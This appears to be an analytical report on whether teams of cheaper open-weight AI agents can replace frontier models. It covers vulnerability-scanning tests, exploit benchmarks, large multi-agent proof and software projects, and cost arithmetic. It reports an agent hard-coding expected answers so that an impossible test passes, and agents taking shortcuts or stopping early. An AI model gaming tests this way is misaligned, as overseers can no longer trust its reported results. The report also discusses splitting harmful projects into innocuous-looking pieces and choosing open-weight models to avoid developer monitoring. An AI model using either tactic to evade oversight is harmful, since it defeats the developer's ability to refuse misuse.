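| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B− |

Together the models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on sound code. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* took this as a sign of terrible specificity. With alarm rates of 100% on faulty code and 67% on sound code, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real flaw by only 1.5.

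The consequences are severe when a model scans a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw, and that the model detects all ten. If a person needs half an hour to check each alarm, the work depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 6,660 | 1 in 667 | 3,335 hours |
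| 10% | 999 | 1 in 101 | 505 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 11 | 55 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 2 | 10 hours |

At $100 an hour, checking the alarms in the first row would cost about $330,000. That is far more than Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost, so the price of the model would hardly affect the total.

The 67% rate is probably too high for ordinary code, since a function that recently contained a flaw still looks suspicious. GPT-OSS-120b also made no mistakes in its three runs, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%. Running a model repeatedly and requiring every run to agree would remove the false alarms from Qwen and Codestral on this function, but not from the three models at the bottom of the table, which made the same mistake every time.

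Fort accepts that a model with so many false alarms would overwhelm developers, and takes this as a reason to build a good system around it. Anthropic's system had an advantage because, for the type of flaw it mostly looked for, a standard tool can confirm that an input makes the program fail. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 Firefox bugs they submitted from Opus 4.6 were real. But the agent first has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which is harder than describing a suspected one.

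### Semgrep's test

On April 17, 2026, the security company Semgrep published *Needles and haystacks*, a test of how much the models depended on being shown where to look. It used the same two flaws and five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight runs with the whole file and eight with only the faulty function.

Semgrep concluded that no model correctly found either flaw when given the whole file, and that none did so reliably when given the single function. It thought models needed a precise description of how a flaw worked to detect it reliably, and it believes AISLE's prompts supplied one. That description of the prompts seems too strong for the FreeBSD one, which Fort says gave background on the function and its input. The OpenBSD prompt did point to the behavior that mattered.

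The individual results are more mixed than the conclusion. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function and part of the mechanism in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven, but only after reporting something else. Given the FreeBSD function alone, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism in every run, and Qwen did so in six. Given the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 and Qwen each identified all three parts of the flaw once and two parts in most other runs.

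This is good evidence that searching for vulnerabilities is harder than recognizing them, but weak evidence that searching requires a frontier model. The strongest closed models available to the public also failed, and Qwen, which Semgrep counts as open-source, came closest when the models were given the entire OpenBSD file. The comparison did not include Mythos.

Eight runs are also too few to rule out that a model would succeed with more tries. Zero successes in eight runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. Even if the rate were 5%, about 60 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one success, and a user of a cheap model could easily afford that many. The user would then have to find the correct report among them.

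Semgrep has its own commercial interest. It sells code scanners that combine language models with conventional analysis, and in *Mythos & Semgrep* it announced a grant from OpenAI's security programme.

### Scanning a whole operating system

AISLE answered the objection about isolated code with a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. Fort's *System Over Model* describes running it on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD with the small closed model GPT-5.4 nano. For each file, the model wrote a security briefing in one call and looked for flaws in another. In further calls, it challenged each finding and could search the rest of the code for evidence. It could not run any code.

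Fort ranked the hundreds of remaining findings by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants, whose models he doesn't name. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. Another, about 26 years old, went to the security team as a possible vulnerability. AISLE's model calls that weekend, including those for a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in total.

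The extra checks also reduced false alarms. Fort ran six models three times each on the file containing CVE-2026-4747, before and after the repair. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original file and falsely reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. An alarm therefore multiplied the odds of a real flaw by about 13, compared with 1.5 in the first test. GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong about the corrected function every time in the first test, was right every time in this one. The two tests used partly different models, but the results strongly support Fort's view that the surrounding system matters.

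Fort's test is still only a partial replication of Anthropic's search. He tested the FreeBSD flaw only on the file that contained it. He argues that a full scan would give the same result because the scanner handles each file separately, but the flaw would also have to rank among the few dozen findings that someone reviews. He does not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw. Of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found in the encryption library OpenSSL, the scanner reliably found only a handful, and some were missed by all six models.

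In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar tried the same scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed every check, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw from Anthropic's announcement. GPT-OSS-20b produced 21 findings and rejected the right one as uncertain.

Gemma detected the missed flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 further rounds of checking. The false alarms were harder to deal with. At Gemma's rate, 35,000 files would produce about 21,000 findings, although these 50 files handle network requests and may look more suspicious than most. An added stage asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut the 30 findings to five, and in a separate test the stage kept the real FreeBSD flaw all five times.

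APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes another researcher's system that reproduced Anthropic's findings and discovered new flaws. The system ran on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Open-weight models can therefore contribute to real searches, but the combined results don't show how much GLM could do alone.

### The criticism of AISLE and Fort's reply

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a professional security tester, argues that AISLE's first test should hardly change anyone's view of Mythos, because the models had hints and isolated code, most of them failed on the harder flaw, and they only described how an exploit might work. The essay notes AISLE's commercial interest and reports that Bruce Schneier, a prominent sceptic who cited the company's research, advises the company. It concludes that Mythos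 is probably much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting zero-days, though not at hacking in general.

Fort replied on the forum, disclosing his position at AISLE. He argued that the company's full system finds flaws that Mythos misses, and that much cheaper models can match Mythos if developers fine-tune them for the task and put them in a good system.

His best evidence comes from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. In May, curl's lead developer reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) that Mythos had found one flaw. Other researchers then searched the program, and the June release fixed 18 flaws, as SecurityWeek also reported. AISLE (2026) received credit for six, twice as many as the next AI security organization.

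The pattern repeated in August, when Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and AISLE then submitted 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that curl's security team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* counts three FreeBSD advisories each for AISLE and Anthropic in April.

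The curl results are more convincing than tests on known flaws, because the models could not have memorized the answers and curl's developers judged the reports. They don't show which system is better overall, since neither side published its spending and a human researcher worked with AISLE's system on at least some of the findings. Mythos also did much better on other software. The forum essay attributes 271 of the 423 security fixes in Firefox in April to it.

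Nobody outside AISLE knows which models made these discoveries, which is the main problem for the substitution argument. Fort told Axios that the system combines proprietary models with fine-tuned open-source ones. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the company describes the models behind its 200 or more published vulnerabilities as widely available or derived from open-source ones. "Widely available" could include the strongest closed models on public sale. AISLE's record therefore shows that a specialized system can beat Mythos on some programs without access to Mythos, but not that weak models are enough.

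### Where substitution works

The tests most clearly show that cheap open-weight models can recognize a fairly simple flaw, such as CVE-2026-4747, when someone gives them the right function. Extra checks can remove many of their false alarms. There is much weaker evidence that these models can recognize subtle flaws, and it rests mainly on one success by GPT-OSS-120b with a hint.

Weaker agents can partly replace a frontier agent in searching for vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 nano found real bugs in FreeBSD at very low cost, but people, and possibly stronger models, sorted the results. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026), a larger comparison, gives some idea of how much such searches miss. It used four programs with 144 known flaws of one type, insecure direct object references.

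| Model | Share of flaws found | Share of alarms that were real | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% | $3.35 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 21.8% | 76.5% | $8.62 |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | not available |

Two open-weight models found more flaws than Mythos, but the comparison is unfair because Mythos ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw, and Semgrep scored it by a different method. The surrounding software can greatly affect how many flaws a model finds. The share that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold among three setups.

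If every flaw were equally hard for Kimi K3, two independent runs would find about 39% of the flaws for $17, slightly more than one Opus 5 run for $22. But if both runs found the same flaws, the second would find nothing new. GPT-5.6 Luna found more than Kimi K3 for less than half the price, so an open-weight model was not necessarily the cheapest way to search.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found it unclear how much better Mythos was at discovering flaws on a fixed budget, because spending on the search rose sharply when the model appeared. It found a clearer advantage in fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, both of which save human time.

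The evidence that many weaker agents can replace a frontier agent is weakest for building exploits. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure this skill. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos achieved the highest level of control on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. No other model did so on any task in the standard setup. One did so on two tasks with its own specialized software, so a better system helped but left most of the gap. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, Mythos succeeded 157 times within a two-hour limit and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, but outside researchers led the work on both benchmarks.

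These tests allowed few attempts per flaw, so they don't rule out gains from many more. The Firefox figures suggest that Opus 4.6 would need about 90 times as many attempts per success as Mythos, if the two models made similar numbers of attempts in that test. Fort assumed that Mythos costs five times as much per token. If attempts with each model also used the same number of tokens, each success would cost about 18 times as much with Opus. This calculation assumes that Opus could eventually exploit the same flaws.

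AISLE didn't test whether its models could build working exploits. Fort suggests that tools and repeated attempts would narrow the gap, but he acknowledges that exploit building may depend more on frontier models. He argues that defenders need to build exploits less often than they need to find and repair flaws. An attacker has to build one unless someone else has already published it.

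## What users of agent teams run and what it costs

People with a large project to finish choose the model most likely to finish it, so their choices are some evidence about whether cheaper agents can replace a frontier one. It is weaker evidence than a benchmark designed to compare models, because most of the people behind the best-known projects had easy access to a frontier model and little reason to try a cheaper one.

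### Four large projects

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. The proof took 11 days. Anthropic used an internal model "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", which generated about 6 billion tokens and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics.

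Even with a strong model, the agents in earlier attempts lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me keeps all the statements in one tree, linked by their proofs, so an agent can see what is still missing and reuse what others have proved. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, and they caught several false ones early. Lean only checks proofs, so without this check agents could spend days trying to prove a false statement.

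Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint that the company gave the agents at the start, so they did not have to plan the work from nothing. Axiom's summary mentions only "AI agents" without naming a model, so the project isn't evidence for or against weaker models.

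The other two projects produced software. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions. The finished compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents wrote a web browser at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Fortune (2026) describes the agents as a team of planners, workers and judges running on OpenAI's models, and *The Ensemble Age* names the model as GPT-5.2.

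| Project | Agents | Model | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens | internal Anthropic model | 11 days | 13 million |
| Finite simple groups | dozens | not named in Axiom's summary | 24 days | 43.1 million |
| C compiler | 16 | Claude Opus 4.6 | two weeks | 100,000 |
| Web browser | hundreds | GPT-5.2 | about a week | over 1 million |

The line counts measure activity more than success. Lean checked every line of the two proofs, and the compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but Lin gives no comparable test result for the browser.

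### Whether weaker models could have done it

The compiler is the most direct evidence, because Carlini had tried the same project with the whole Claude 4 series. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, released only three months before Opus 4.6, produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Carlini doesn't say whether Opus 4.5 also had 16 agents and a similar budget, so it might have done better with more agents.

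Opus 4.6 also reached a limit. Linux needs 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes to start on an ordinary PC, but Claude's compiler could only produce a version larger than 60 kilobytes. It therefore uses GCC, an established compiler, for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix this and several other faults but did not fully succeed, and new features frequently broke old ones. More sessions with the same team would probably not have helped much.

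Lin also found large differences between models on long tasks. GPT-5.2 stayed focused and followed instructions, whereas Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Carlini worked around early stopping with a short program that restarted Claude whenever it finished, but shortcuts are harder to deal with because someone has to notice them.

None of these four projects is known to have run on open-weight models alone. They are famous examples rather than a survey, so a comparable project that used only open-weight models may exist. Moonshot offers an agent swarm for its Kimi models, so software for running large open-weight teams is available, but that doesn't show that anyone has finished a project of this size with it. The web applications that Wu and colleagues built with Kimi K2 agents were much smaller.

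A good test would be to repeat the Fermat project with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores about as high on Raschka's index as Claude Fable 5.1. The attempt could well fail, since AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but fell behind on a long one. A success would mostly show that open-weight models reach the frontier's level after a few months. To show that using more agents can make up for weaker ones, the project would have to succeed with a model clearly weaker than the one Anthropic used.

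### Mixed arrangements

Many users have a frontier model plan the work, review it or handle the hard cases, and give the rest to cheaper models.

Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, split the work between two models because of the limits on his subscription. He wanted a computer-checked proof of a recent result in financial mathematics, a field he says he knows little about. Claude Fable 5 drafted as much as its token limit allowed, and then Claude Opus 5 continued from Fable's notes and plans. After three weeks he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines. The project shows how to ration a frontier model, but it doesn't show how to do without one, because both models are closed.

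*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes a setup that uses open-weight models for most of the work. Mane cites an estimate that reading accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session, so he avoids giving the frontier model long texts. The frontier model plans and reviews, a rented open-weight model reads large amounts of code, and a 27-billion-parameter model on a machine at his desk writes the changes. The small model performed almost as well as a frontier model when he had already specified the change.

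The small model was much worse at judging its own work. Mane set an impossible task, where the honest result was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the agent hard-coded the expected answer to make the test pass. He therefore has the frontier model check the result, but lets it read only the specification and the change, because reading everything the small model had read would eliminate most of the saving. These are one engineer's trials, and all 13 configurations used the same family of models.

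*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) tested cheaper models on a banking benchmark. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model because the same prompt can cause different models to fail in different ways. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar then measured success at three budget settings, using tasks held back from the tuning.

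The 7% in his title includes the cost of running the models but not the developers' time. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per task and adapting the cheaper system takes $5,000 of developer time. The system saves 93 cents per task, so it pays for itself after about 5,400 tasks. A bank could run that many tasks quickly, but someone with a single unusual project never would. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which is much easier for routine work.

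The fintech company Revolut runs open-weight GLM models on its own hardware as the default for its engineers and keeps frontier services for exceptions. AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026) summarizes a talk about this by David Abitbol, who leads infrastructure there. Coding times improved by roughly 60% when Revolut moved to GLM 5.1, though Abitbol's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from other changes. Engineers had previously saved their limited tokens for difficult code, and cheaper access let them also use agents for the work around it.

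### Why a mixed team is not full substitution

If the cheap part of the system costs c per task, a frontier attempt costs F, and a share h of tasks goes to the frontier model, the average cost is:

cost per task = c + hF

With c at 3% of F and h at 4%, the total is 7% of the frontier price. The frontier model handles only 4% of the tasks, but the system would fail on most of those without it. That loss is small if the tasks are separate customer questions. But if a project has 50 tasks that must all succeed, the chance that it contains no hard cases is only 13%, assuming they are spread at random.

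The developer of the frontier model can still refuse the hard requests, but it has less control than if the model did the whole job. The developer sees only isolated technical questions, which may look harmless even when the project is harmful.

### The break-even rule

A user who wants to avoid the frontier model altogether has to pay for extra attempts. Suppose that k attempts by a weaker agent succeed as often as one attempt by a frontier agent. They are cheaper only if:

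k × w + V < F

Here w is the cost of one weak attempt, F is the cost of one frontier attempt, and V is the extra cost of checking k results instead of one.

Current prices suggest how large k can be. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models, puts the median price of closed models at 5.6 times that of open-weight ones (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 9.05). If both agents use the same number of tokens per attempt, the user can buy five weak attempts for the price of one closed-model attempt, or between three and nine across the interval. The table shows how often the weaker agent then has to succeed per attempt, assuming attempts are independent and checking is perfect and free.

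| Frontier agent, one attempt | Weaker agent, 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 13% | 7% |
| 70% | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| 90% | 54% | 37% | 23% |

These requirements are not very strict. An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier would often meet them on average, but not on tasks where it has blind spots.

Stopping at the first success makes the weaker agent even cheaper. The success rate it needs to break even with a frontier agent that succeeds 70% of the time then falls from 21% to 12.5%. But at that rate it may need about nine attempts, one after another, so the user waits longer.

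Extra tokens can use up the price advantage just as easily. If the weaker agent needs three times as many tokens per attempt, as GLM-5.3 did on the circuit design benchmark, a 5.6-fold price advantage shrinks to 1.9-fold, and two attempts cost more than one by the stronger agent.

Checking the agents' work also costs money. If a frontier attempt costs $1, five weak attempts cost 89 cents, which leaves 11 cents for four extra checks. An engineer paid $60 an hour earns that in about six seconds, so only automatic checks are affordable. If the frontier attempt costs $1,000, the same calculation leaves about 27 minutes of the engineer's time for each extra check, which is enough to review a short report but not a compiler. For most work, the rule favors weak agents only if a program can do the checking, and the cost of automatic judges must be included. GPT-5.4 nano's eight attempts, with judging,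 cost about as much as one run of Claude Opus 4.5.

### What the price data measure

The 5.6-fold price difference comes from the catalog of OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many developers. The analysis covers 152 open-weight and 206 closed models. The median price, assuming three input tokens for every output token, is $1.98 per million tokens for closed models and $0.35 for open-weight ones.

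The median counts each model once, regardless of how many people use it or how good it is, so a small open-weight model that could never replace a frontier agent lowers the median as much as a strong one does. The best open-weight models can have a much smaller cost advantage. In AISI's long hacking runs, GLM-5.2 cost more than half as much as Claude Opus 4.6.

The assumed mix of tokens doesn't suit agents well either. Carlini's agent team read about 14 tokens for every token it wrote. Developers price input and output separately, and many discount text the model has already read, so two models with the same blended price can cost very different amounts to run.

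The Stochastic Parrot describes the gap as flat since 2023, but its data support only the weaker claim of no detectable change. Its regression showed no significant trend, and the confidence interval ranges from the gap shrinking by almost half every year to it growing by about 30% a year.

Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) reaches a very different result, partly because it takes quality into account. Village estimated each model's capability from public benchmarks and its cost per task from evaluators' runs. It then found the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets, ranging from 1% to 300% of the cost of a task with GPT-5 at high effort. On October 31, 2026, that model was open-weight at 3% of the budgets, down from 41% in June.

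| Date | Share of budgets where an open-weight model was best |
|---|---|
| End of September 2025 | 52% |
| End of December 2025 | 30% |
| End of March 2026 | 26% |
| End of June 2026 | 41% |
| End of September 2026 | 20% |
| October 31, 2026 | 3% |

The share changes so quickly because only the best model at each budget counts. DeepSeek V4 Flash alone led at nearly a third of the budgets in June. Then OpenAI released two cheap models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, which took the lead at most budgets even though the open-weight models had not become worse or more expensive. An open-weight model also loses a budget if it is 1% less capable than a closed model at the same price, a difference most users would hardly notice.

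The open-weight share also depends on the budgets Village chose. It rises to 16% if the range runs from 0.3% to 1,000% of GPT-5's cost, because very small open-weight models win at the cheapest end. Village sells a data product and ends its article by inviting readers to sign up. It doesn't appear to sell either kind of model, so it probably has more to gain from a striking headline than from a particular winner. It also publishes its quarterly history and the results with other ranges, which makes it easier to put the drop in context.

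Both findings can be true. Open-weight models are usually cheaper per token, but for most budgets a buyer can now get more capability per task from a closed model. Village suggests that closed-model laboratories can train small models on the outputs of their own best models, and that serving many customers may lower their costs.

For an ordinary customer, this weakens the case for a team of open-weight agents, since a cheap closed model is often a better replacement for an expensive one. It matters much less to someone who chose an open-weight model to avoid monitoring, because they can't use GPT-6 Luna for that purpose at any price.

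Village's comparison also leaves out repeated attempts. Its chart plots each model once, at its usual cost per task, so the results can't show whether three runs of a cheaper model would beat one run of the best model at the same total price.

### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold per year. At that rate, the cost falls about 1.9-fold in three months and 4.5-fold in seven, the low and high ends of the open-weight lag. In an example from Village, a task that cost 79 cents with GPT-5 at its launch cost about 2 cents with a newer model in October 2026, which suggests a similar or slightly faster fall.

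Falling prices let more people afford large numbers of attempts, including hostile users with little money. They don't necessarily help the weaker agent compete with the frontier agent, because if w and F fall equally fast, k in the break-even rule stays the same.

Human checking doesn't get cheaper as fast as models do. In the example with a $1,000 frontier attempt, a 13-fold fall in all model prices cuts the time available for each extra check from 27 minutes to about two. Falling model prices therefore make an automatic verifier more important and can make a stronger model a better buy for work that people have to review.

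### Elapsed time

Parallel agents save time only on steps that don't depend on each other. Let W be the time one agent would need for all the work, and L the time needed for the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. With n agents, the project takes at least:

time ≥ the larger of W/n and L

Once W/n is smaller than L, more agents don't help.

A team including researchers at Tsinghua University carried out a second project on finite simple groups. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the proof of one major theorem contained 30,298 statements, and that the longest chain of dependent statements was 458 long. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depended on, no number of agents could finish more than 66 times faster than one. Working in parallel actually made the work 4.2 times faster. The system ran independent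 tasks in parallel, but worked one at a time on changes that could affect the whole project.

Mathematicians can avoid some of the waiting because a proof can use a statement that nobody has proved yet. This lets agents work on the top and bottom of the tree at the same time. If the unproved statement turns out to be false, everything built on it may be wasted, which is another reason for the checks in the Fermat project.

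In Carlini's software project, the agents worked well in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. Compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. On that task, the team was no more useful than one agent.

*The Ensemble Age* attributes this to a lack of diversity among copies of one model. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because different models would also have hit whichever bug stopped the compiler first. Carlini solved the problem without changing the model. He had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest, so that each agent could search for bugs in different files. This worked because a finished compiler already existed, and a team building something new usually has no such reference.

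Coordination can slow a team down even when the work can be divided. At Cursor, Lin first let agents claim tasks in a shared file that only one agent could change at a time. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Without a leader, they also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Separating planners from workers solved most of these problems. An extra agent for quality control created new delays, and Lin removed it.

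### Hardware

Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately also needs hardware. If each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters takes half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of eight Nvidia B200 processors. The text that the agents are working on takes additional memory.

The first copy of a model is by far the most expensive, because once the weights are in memory, the same machines can serve many agents at once. This supports the case for replacing one frontier agent with many weaker ones. Revolut uses 56 B200 processors to serve GLM 5.3 to roughly 2,000 engineers. If each processor rents for $4 an hour, that costs about $160,000 a month, or $80 per engineer. Extra attempts are almost free while the machines have spare capacity. After that, they have to wait in a queue or the company has to add hardware.

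How well the machines are set up can matter as much as a model's listed price. Mane measured a roughly tenfold difference in usable speed across three ways of serving the same model on the same computer. That difference is larger than the typical price gap between closed and open-weight models.
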